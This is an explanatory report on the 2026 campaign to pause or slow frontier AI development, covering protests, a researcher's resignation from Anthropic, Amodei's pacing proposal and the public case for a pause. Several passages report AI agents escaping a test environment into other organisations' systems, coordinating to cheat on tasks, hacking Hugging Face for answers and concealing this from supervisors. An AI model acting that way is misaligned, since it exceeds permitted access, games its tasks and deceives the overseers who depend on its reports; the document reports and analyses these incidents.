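Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September brought the campaign many recruits. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days. Supporters demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September. American crowds stayed small, with about two dozen people at a San Francisco protest on 17 September and, by KQED's count, about two dozen again at the October walkout. If each of the 50 cities had drawn that many, the national total would have been about 1,200. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) dismissed the September protests in San Francisco, Bellevue and Poland as a manufactured panic.

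PauseAI UK marched again on 21 November, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, put the turnout at about 1,000, most of them young. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, refers only to "hundreds". Even 1,000 would be at most about one in twenty of the people who had signed up in September. On 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds along the same route (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

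PauseAI UK's organiser estimates that its protests have roughly doubled in size every seven months. At that rate, a turnout of 300 in February would grow to about 700 in late November, so a crowd of 1,000 would be ahead of the trend. But growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years.

The chapter hopes to get there faster. In one of its scenarios, an AI disaster short of extinction frightens millions of people, a million march on Westminster and the prime minister opens talks on a global pause. A reader of the plan put the odds at about 0.5%, multiplying a 50% chance that the protests keep doubling, a 10% chance of the disaster and a 10% chance that the government responds. The organiser replied that a disaster was more likely, perhaps 30%, and that a government would be fairly likely to act after one. The reader also asked how much of this would happen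 without PauseAI, and how much leverage Britain would have over a treaty. Those questions seem harder, since a disaster of that size might lead to mass protests whoever organised them.

### Extinction, jobs and water

In February the coalition's marchers made two main demands, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). They wanted the government to set up binding citizens' assemblies, and they wanted a global pause on frontier research. These demands can conflict, because an assembly could hear the evidence and vote to continue the research, perhaps with better pay for artists and limits on data centres. Pull the Plug would then have the process it asked for, but PauseAI would not get a pause.

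A pause also wouldn't address many of the marchers' complaints. A reporter for Transformer met a picture-book author who had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". She was angry that companies had copied artists' work and were using it to replace them. If training stopped tomorrow, existing models could still imitate her. A law requiring payment for the copying might satisfy her, but it wouldn't help the marcher who feared that a superhuman AI would kill everyone.

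Artists can organise without PauseAI. In June, IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) described their campaigns over copyright, jobs and creative control, three months before the risk of extinction from AI dominated the news.

Some campaigners think that warning about future risks does harm. The blogger sayyesdono, who marched in February, complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that the speeches sounded like "AI hype". On this view, telling a crowd that AI may soon be powerful enough to end humanity repeats the companies' sales pitch. PauseAI UK puts future risks ahead of present harms because it considers the future risks more severe and expects a movement built around them to grow faster as AI improves.

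The groups also recruit differently. Pull the Plug's sign-up form lets marchers join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. PauseAI UK avoids party politics and uses neutral language, hoping to attract people who would not normally protest. A conservative who fears superintelligence might feel out of place in any of those blocs, and a trade unionist might find PauseAI's focus on a single issue too narrow.

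Still, many supporters hold both sets of worries. In September a Pull the Plug activist interrupted a panel at an AI event in London, as Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*. She told the speakers that people feared a 10% chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years, and also that 500 data centres would bring drought to two thirds of the country. Lurken sees "good points on both sides" and does not think campaigners have to choose. PauseAI UK presents the risks as a single spectrum, with lost jobs and autonomous weapons at the near end and extinction at the far end.

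In February the two camps marched together, in roughly equal numbers by PauseAI UK's estimate. In the autumn each led its own march, two weeks apart. Scheduling may have been the only reason, but one joint march would have been a better measure of the coalition's strength.

### Money for and against

The AI industry has far more money for political campaigning than pause advocates do. Leading the Future, an American super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported raising $125 million in 2025, roughly 200 times what PauseAI operated on over three years. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political committees.

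These groups spend mainly on fights over ordinary regulation. Leading the Future wants one set of national rules instead of separate state laws, and an early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. Candidates who saw the group target Bores could reasonably conclude that supporting a pause would be even riskier.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is more than 30 times PauseAI's three-year total, but none of it was for a pause. The Future of Life Institute is the only pause campaigner with money on the industry's scale, though its 2021 windfall also has to pay for research grants and work on nuclear and biological risks.

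## Why did calls to slow AI become major news in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Until then, the largest march for a pause had drawn a few hundred people. Within a week, the heads of the best-known AI companies, the American president and the Chinese government had all taken public positions on slowing AI development.

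### Before the resignation

Many people inside the industry were already worried. At the end of July, more than 1,000 tech employees, including Dario Amodei, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the number at about 1,337, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The employees wanted an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research, but left open when those tools should be used.

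That summer, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into other organisations' computer systems without permission. In August, the blogger thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had become far more alarmed as they learned the details.

By 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. Sloan (2026) quoted him in *Pacing consensus* and found it striking that people at the top of the industry were starting to agree. Pachocki had therefore publicly called for a slowdown at least two days before Coxon did.

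### Coxon's thread

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs vast quantities of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic, which he had considered more careful. His posts made four main claims:

- Neither company acts responsibly. Both are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".
- The people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press.
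- AI systems will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources, and progress is not slowing.
- People at Anthropic understand the stakes but keep going, because they think nobody else will act responsibly.

He concluded that no company could responsibly build superhuman AI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and he left the industry. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake.

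Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed. His work on pretraining gives him less authority on his third claim, which is a forecast, because experts who do the same work disagree about how fast AI will improve.

His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in Newsday. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) shows the first post with 172 million views, 167,000 reposts and 801,000 likes. X can count the same person several times, so the number of readers was smaller. The second post, in which he warned that AI could kill everyone, had 26.6 million views, less than a sixth as many. Most of the audience on X therefore saw a researcher quit and accuse two companies of gambling with people's lives, and many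 would have learned of the extinction claim only later, from the news.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He considered the risk from current models low. Two current Anthropic employees also publicly agreed with Coxon.

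Hubinger agreed with a slightly weaker claim than Coxon's. Coxon had said by the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger said within ten years. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal judgement that nobody can check against a record of past cases. His statement that the company has no plan is stronger evidence, because he would know.

Sceptics had long suspected AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon expected this charge and denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, made it anyway, calling existential risk Anthropic's real marketing department. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to look powerful. But Coxon had left, and "we have no plan" is unlikely to attract investors. The marketing theory fits some of the industry's earlier warnings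 better than his.

### Amodei's essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, four days after the thread. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer. The other was the incident with OpenAI's agents. That incident did little damage, but he feared that more capable agents, if no better aligned, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months. Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents, so he did not treat the problem as one company's failure.

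The incident is evidence of how such agents can behave. The timeline of six to twelve months for agents to become more dangerous is Amodei's own estimate, and the case for acting immediately depends heavily on it.

His plan had three steps:

1. *Outside evaluators.* Each frontier company gives an independent team, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Anthropic committed to this step at once.
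2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and its allies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify one.

The first step is the easiest because a company can take it alone, but it does not slow AI development by itself. In Amodei's outline, the evaluators verify, report and assess, but they cannot order a halt. They are mainly useful for the second step, since no company will hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its competitors are doing the same.

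### How pacing differs from a pause

Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models while outsiders check their work, and he wrote that progress "will still seem fast". PauseAI's proposed treaty would instead halt the training of the most powerful models. The headlines could obscure this difference and make it sound as if Amodei had joined the campaigners.

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave the clearest account of the disagreement after Amodei's second essay in November. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he thought American companies should resume, but as slowly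 as they could without losing.

Amodei and Lifland differ mainly on how long alignment will take. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thought making it very small would take many years. If Amodei is right, companies can find the time by going more slowly, but if Lifland is right, slowing down would use up the available time without solving the problem.

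At a conference on 15 September, Amodei said that companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value they could get from AI even if its development froze (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). If so, most of the benefits of existing models would still be available during a pause. This helps the campaigners' case, at least for a short pause, because Amodei has cited AI's great benefits as a reason against pausing.

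### The limits set by China

Amodei's willingness to slow down depended on the size of America's lead. A country can spend a year on safety and stay ahead if it leads by two years, but not if it leads by three months. His essay asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He believed these measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

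Amodei wrote in the same essay that global pacing would need China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while advocating measures to hold it back (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that America wanted technological hegemony. Shortly before the two countries' leaders were due to meet in Washington, the foreign ministry called the essay's warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering" (NPR, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

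Chinese state media had obvious reasons to attack the essay, but the chip controls do present a real difficulty. They make it safer for America to slow down alone, and they could also make China less willing to sign an agreement. Someone who expects no agreement anyway will think the controls are worth that risk. Lifland needs an agreement because he thinks the current lead is nowhere near long enough.

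Objections also came from the United States. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the country could not simply stop while China continued. But he asked how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh them, he saw no reason to assume that America would still control it.

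### What the other company heads said

Sam Altman agreed within hours. He wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The software developer Reece (2026) wrote in *Pacing the frontier* that this "feels big" because Altman and Amodei agree on so little.

Altman later clarified that AI would still improve rapidly, but more slowly than it could, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) "have significant costs". The slowdown he described is mostly a side effect of doing safety work properly. Amodei's second step goes further because companies would agree to limit how fast they advance. OpenAI had moved towards that position days before the essay, when its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, promised to support international approaches to deciding when development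 should "slow or stop".

Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Musk had signed the 2023 letter, so the opinion was not new. In the reply, he did not mention evaluators or say what his company, SpaceXAI, would do.

According to Trent, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours. Supporting pacing commits him to much less than Michaël Trazzi had demanded in his hunger strike a year earlier, which was a promise to stop if every other major company did.

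Mark Zuckerberg refused. In a post on X on 15 September, which did not name Anthropic, the head of Meta gave these reasons:

- Every lab has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to move at the speed that safe training requires. It doesn't need an agreement with the others.
- Customers will insist on safety. People won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, so companies that want customers will align their models.
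- Companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.
- Meta had already acted alone. It held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without first asking other companies to do the same.
- Companies should use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. He called this one of the best ways to develop AI safely.
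- A good future depends on "maintaining the right balance of power".

ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) covers the points about responsibility, liability, Muse and computing power, and Quiroz-Gutierrez covers those about customers and the balance of power. Zuckerberg did not oppose every pause, and later that month he said AI firms could pause development over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

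His argument about customers works well for faults they can see. If an agent books the wrong flight, its owner will complain or switch to another agent. The argument works less well when the agent does exactly what its owner wants and harms somebody else, or when the company is still testing the model and has no customers for it. The incident that worried Amodei happened during testing. Liability covers harm to outsiders, but only after it happens, and no court could award damages for the outcome Coxon feared.

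The Muse delay shows that a company will sometimes hold back a consumer product. It is weak evidence about whether a company would stop training while a competitor pulled ahead, which was Coxon's point. Zuckerberg's suggestion about computing power is more useful, because using less computing power for self-improvement would slow the process Amodei fears most. But without outside evaluators, nobody outside a company could tell whether it was doing this.

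Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, took a similar view. He said that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

Competition law is also a reason for caution, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 20 September the plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals were making much the same argument as Zuckerberg.

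Some critics thought pacing suited the companies that proposed it. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had had two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A slower race would help it stay ahead. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the companies might be sincere but thought the extra time would also be strategically useful to them. These points don't make Amodei's argument wrong, but they are good reasons to want someone other than the leading companies to set the limits.

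### Anthropic's reasons for continuing

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but only Coxon left. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise in its safety charter to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, The Straits Times reported. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and AI would become less safe.

Coxon described and rejected this reasoning. It depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would replace it, and Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought neither was acting responsibly. A coordinated slowdown, which the July appeal had asked for, would avoid the problem because rivals would slow down too.

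In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei objected to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This is hard to reconcile with the February argument, since the less cautious rivals would remain after Anthropic stopped.

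### Why this warning spread

People have offered at least four explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The midterm elections are the explanation with the least evidence. They were eight weeks away, which gave politicians a reason to take up the subject. Senator Bernie Sanders backed Coxon the next day and promised a bill. On 14 September, President Trump rejected pacing and called the whole idea a "sick conspiracy", which kept it in the news. But the thread had spread around the world before either of them spoke, so the elections may have prolonged the story, but there is no direct evidence that they started it.

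The messenger matters more, though it is hard to say what set Coxon apart. He wasn't famous, and Hindustan Times titled its article *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026). Other researchers, some of them better known, had left both companies over safety in recent years, so an insider's resignation alone doesn't explain the attention. But Coxon accused two companies at once, wrote in short, plain sentences, and was not leaving for a competitor. Those differences could have helped, but there is no way to test whether they did.

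There is better evidence that the incident mattered, at least within the industry. Amodei named it as one of his two reasons, and people who follow AI closely had become more alarmed by August. It also gave journalists a recent event to report alongside a prediction, when earlier warnings had mostly been about things that had not happened yet. But the incident had been public for weeks without causing anything like the reaction to Coxon, so it probably did more to prepare the audience than to start the story.

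Anthropic's agreement with Coxon best explains why the story lasted. The company's head of alignment science confirmed Coxon's main point within a day, rather than dismissing Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, so the first wire reports could print the accusation and the confirmation together. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing to slow AI development. It seemed to reach far more people than Amodei's earlier essays, the journalist Shultz (2026) writes under the title *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

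Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had already agreed about the danger in 2023, when they signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The news in 2026 was that a senior Anthropic researcher admitted the company had no plan for superintelligence, and that company heads called for slower progress. In 2023, a reader could assume that the signatories were dealing with the problem, but that was much harder to believe after Hubinger's reply.

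Nathan Gardels made a related claim in the title of an essay for the magazine Noema, *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*. The claim is plausible, since people tend to worry more when the experts in charge are worried too. But it is difficult to test here because the resignation, the reply and the essay all came within five days, so polls taken that month can measure how worried people were but not which of the three caused it.

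## What case for a pause is put to the general public?

Campaigners, authors and politicians give the public at least five reasons for a pause. They argue that people may lose control of AI, that nobody can show it is safe, that no company can leave the race on its own, that a few firms are deciding for everyone, and that workers need time to adapt. Many speakers use several of these reasons in one speech, but each rests on its own premises, and somebody who accepts one may have no reason to support the restriction that another would justify.

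### Loss of control

The best-known version is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose TIME essay had demanded a worldwide shutdown two years earlier, and Nate Soares, who heads the research institute Yudkowsky founded. In outline, they argue:

1. Nobody can read a trained AI's weights well enough to find the system's goals or correct them.
2. Training favours systems that pursue goals, because those systems do better at most tasks.
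3. The goals that emerge will almost certainly differ from the ones people wanted.
4. A superintelligence would want the resources people live on and would win any conflict over them. Nobody can predict its moves, just as a chess player who is sure to lose to a computer cannot say how.
5. So if anyone builds one with today's methods, everyone dies, and all countries must halt large-scale development of general AI.

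Penguin, the British publisher of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls superintelligence a "global suicide bomb" on its page for the book. The book's authors might exempt narrow systems from a pause, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which is based on a comparison between training and evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. A reader can accept this comparison and still ask how far an AI's goals would be from the intended ones. A small difference might make an AI irritating or expensive. For everyone to die, the difference would have to be so large that the AI had no use for people, and nobody could be able to fix it afterwards.

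Recent events give the premise some support. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary, that AI agents at OpenAI spent the summer coordinating to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. Walker (2026) adds in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that more than a thousand of them hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI had clearly not got the behaviour it wanted. But the agents were still trying to finish a task that people had set them, which is very different from having no use for people.

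Other experts make the same argument with weaker premises. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if companies build it without better alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He wrote that most people "could" then die. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) also describes a slower route, in which people lose influence gradually rather than in a sudden takeover. The writer thinks extinction could be more likely than not and wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems. But if the slow route is the real danger, a ban on new models might not be enough, because people could also hand too many decisions to existing ones.

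The book sold well enough to reach seventh place on the New York Times list for combined print and electronic non-fiction and eighth for hardcovers, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The list ranks weekly sales without giving totals. At one point before publication, advance orders were about 5,000. Even a very successful book has a small audience compared with the 172 million views of Jacob Coxon's first post, but some of this book's readers were influential. Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio praised it, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

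Reviewers of the book were divided. Tom Whipple of The Times found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Steven Levy, in Wired, thought the scenarios too bizarre to be true but could not be sure. Ian Leslie enjoyed the book for The Observer, but doubted that superintelligence was close or that it would probably end humanity. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker complained that the authors "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims". Clara Collier, in Asterisk, thought the book left some premises only partly explained. Her criticism is harder to dismiss as a newcomer's reaction, because the magazine is linked to the effective altruism movement, which has worried about AI for years.

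All these reviews came out before the break-ins of 2026. Those incidents have partly weakened Becker's complaint about evidence, but not Collier's, because they don't show how AI would go from cheating to killing everyone.

### Nobody can show that it is safe

A second argument rests on uncertainty rather than a prediction of disaster. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, made it in TIME on 3 October 2026. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving did not claim the figure was precise, and compared the odds to a coin flip because experts still disagree about several of the most basic questions.

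He argues that smarter-than-human AI could kill everyone, that experts cannot yet say how likely this is, and that they will not know until it is too late to change course. He concludes that people must act without that knowledge and pause AI development now.

On the first premise, *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the essay, lists the four skills Irving thinks an AI would need: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other agents. He considers them very close to what companies already deliberately train for.

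The third premise matters most, because governments could reasonably wait for the evidence if it were going to arrive in time. Irving doubts that it will. People can usually tell today whether a model's work is good and correct it, but he has argued elsewhere that once models pass human ability, they will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. Developers would then have to rely on the systems they were trying to check. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about dates in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their book. They write that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and that people who wait to find out will not act at all.

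Others respond to the uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on AI developers. In *Stop!*, Ralston (2026) asks them for "clear evidence that the systems are safe" before they create AI that rapidly improves itself. Geoff Ralston used to run Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, so he is not an obvious opponent of fast-growing technology companies. Drug makers already carry a similar burden, since they must test a medicine before selling it.

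AI companies could not meet Ralston's standard today. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that Anthropic, before selling shares, warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who studies the inner workings of models, says this way of checking them can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI in *Expert Comment*.

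The same facts create a difficulty for Ralston. A drug company can run a trial, after which a regulator approves or rejects the drug. If no test could give clear evidence that a superintelligence was safe, a rule requiring it would be a permanent ban, which some people who favor a demanding test would not support.

### Do the odds matter?

Published estimates of the danger vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun calls every figure a wild guess and considers doom much less likely than nuclear war. Some of the figures refer to extinction and others to the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control. Henry cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the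 question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Critics thought the wording encouraged alarm.

Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November that whether the probability was 5%, 50% or 90% made little difference, since any of these was a reason to prepare. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does not know how worried to be, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because of the stakes. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives on average, a thousandth of the world's population.

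That is a good reason to do something about the risk, but it does not yet show that the something should be a pause. Henry starts from the same uncertainty and uses it to argue for research into the inner workings of AI models. To get from uncertainty to a pause, a person also has to compare what the pause would achieve with what it would cost. In symbols, a pause is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

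where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that probability the pause removes, L is the loss and C is everything people give up by pausing. Suppose p is 10%, the pause removes a tenth of it, and L is 8.2 billion lives. The left side comes to 82 million lives, which would justify a very expensive pause. But if p is 50% and the pause removes none of it, the left side is zero. A pause that let more careless developers take over would make r negative.

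Public arguments focus on p and pay much less attention to r, which matters just as much. Katja Grace, whose 2022 essay asked why specialists avoided the subject, is more concerned with C. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the cost of regulating too much, including accidental slowing, is minuscule compared with the cost of regulating too little. If she is right, r does not have to be large to justify a pause, but it does have to be above zero.

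### The race

Heads of AI companies often say they would prefer to go slower but cannot do it alone. This explains why someone might publicly warn about a technology while still building it, and it is the main popular argument for government intervention.

A table with two companies, each choosing whether to go slower or race, shows how the argument works. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters. A higher number means a better result for that company, after counting its share of the harm from any disaster.

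| | Company B goes slower | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A goes slower | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| Company A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B goes slower, A does best by going slower too, because 4 is more than 3. If B races, A does best by racing, because 2 is more than 0. Both companies do better if they both go slower (top left) than if they both race (bottom right), but they can get stuck racing if neither trusts the other. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will do the same.

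Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, apply the parable to AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). The stag is a safe, shared slowdown, and the hare is a temporary lead. There are two hunts, one among companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the second as their main excuse in the first, arguing that if America slows down, China wins.

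The argument depends on each company preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If the 3 in the table were a 5, so that a lead was worth more than a shared slowdown, A would do best by racing whatever B did. The companies would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone would not help, because each would race even if it were certain that the other would slow down.

The two games need different solutions. In a stag hunt, the players mostly need to know what the others are doing. Landemore and Tang therefore ask for verification and for a witness every party trusts. They do not think evaluators the companies hire themselves can reassure a rival, let alone a foreign government. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to punish any company that races. A 3-point fine for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other company did. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,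 Karpf (2026) has the second problem in mind. He points out that bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared outside evaluators, have an effect only because governments can impose serious penalties.

Several company leaders endorsed a slower pace in September, which suggests the companies are in a stag hunt, but those endorsements don't commit them to slowing down. Karpf notes that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Mark Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown. The table also includes only two players, and each additional player makes it harder to trust the group. Irving thinks the real group is still small. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that agreement among fewer than ten people would probably be enough to slow AI down, though he thought it would be hard to get.

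### A few firms are deciding for everyone

Senator Bernie Sanders makes the argument from consent most often. When he announced his bill on 3 September, he wrote that humanity's future should not belong to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and that people in America and throughout the world must determine it. The argument is roughly that superintelligence could change or end everybody's life, that people should have a say in a risk that large, and that the few companies now taking it for them should stop until the public has decided.

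Sanders also wrote that if the heads of AI companies admit they are losing control of their technology, society would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" he told the Associated Press in an interview that appears in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026). This argument relies on the companies' own statements, and a voter who distrusts AI companies might ask why these statements should be believed.

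Many people accept the first three steps but struggle with the last, which is that companies should stop until the public has decided. They see no reason why companies shouldn't carry on in the meantime. The usual answer is that a company can resume after a pause, but nobody can undo superintelligence. The argument from consent therefore depends on a premise from the argument about loss of control. Without that premise, the need for consent would justify a vote, a law or a tax, but not necessarily a halt.

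Who counts as the public also matters. An Irish Times (2026) editorial headed "time for a pause" calls for an international agreement because the industry cannot set its own rules. The London marchers pictured with Gardels's Noema essay wanted a pause until legislation provided safety measures and democratic controls. Both would leave the decision to governments. But American voters elected Donald Trump, and Kornbluh quotes him as saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. If consent means a decision by elected leaders, the American government has decided against a pause.

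Landemore and Tang avoid this problem by proposing a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both the companies and national governments. It would have a better claim than Congress to speak for people in Kenya or Indonesia, who would share the risk but cannot vote in American elections. Its independence would also weaken it, because it would have no police, courts or inspectors of its own. If rival companies and countries accepted it, it could still act as a witness they all believed.

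### Jobs, inequality and time to adapt

Many people fear that AI will take jobs faster than workers can retrain and faster than governments can change schools, taxes and welfare. They argue that a slower pace would give everyone time to adapt. Labour unions and the organisers of the October walkout make this argument, and the 2023 open letter had already asked whether society should automate every job.

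This argument assumes that speed is the problem. If AI were going to replace translators in any case, a five-year delay would help a 61-year-old translator, who could retire first, much more than a 25-year-old, who would gain only if somebody used the time to prepare. The argument also assumes that new models do the damage, which is doubtful in the short run. Ralston points out that businesses have only begun to use the models they have. He finds this reassuring because a halt would preserve most of the benefits, but it could also leave most of the disruption in place.

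If a call centre's owner has just bought an AI agent, a halt to training would not save any job that the agent can already do. A limit on how quickly companies may replace staff with AI would save some of those jobs for a while, and AI developers could continue training. A worker worried about losing their job should therefore ask for slower deployment.

People who fear losing control of AI, by contrast, should ask for a pause on training and internal use, because use in workplaces such as call centres matters little for this danger. OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, when no customer was using them. A law that kept a new model out of offices for two years would still let the company that made it run it internally, where it could help build the next one.

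Inequality is an even less direct argument for a pause. Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's share sale made hundreds of employees worth more than $100 million each. Sanders's June 2026 bill would address such gaps with a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund. Such a tax could work at any speed of development. A pause alone would leave the shares with their current owners.

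### Has anyone done this before?

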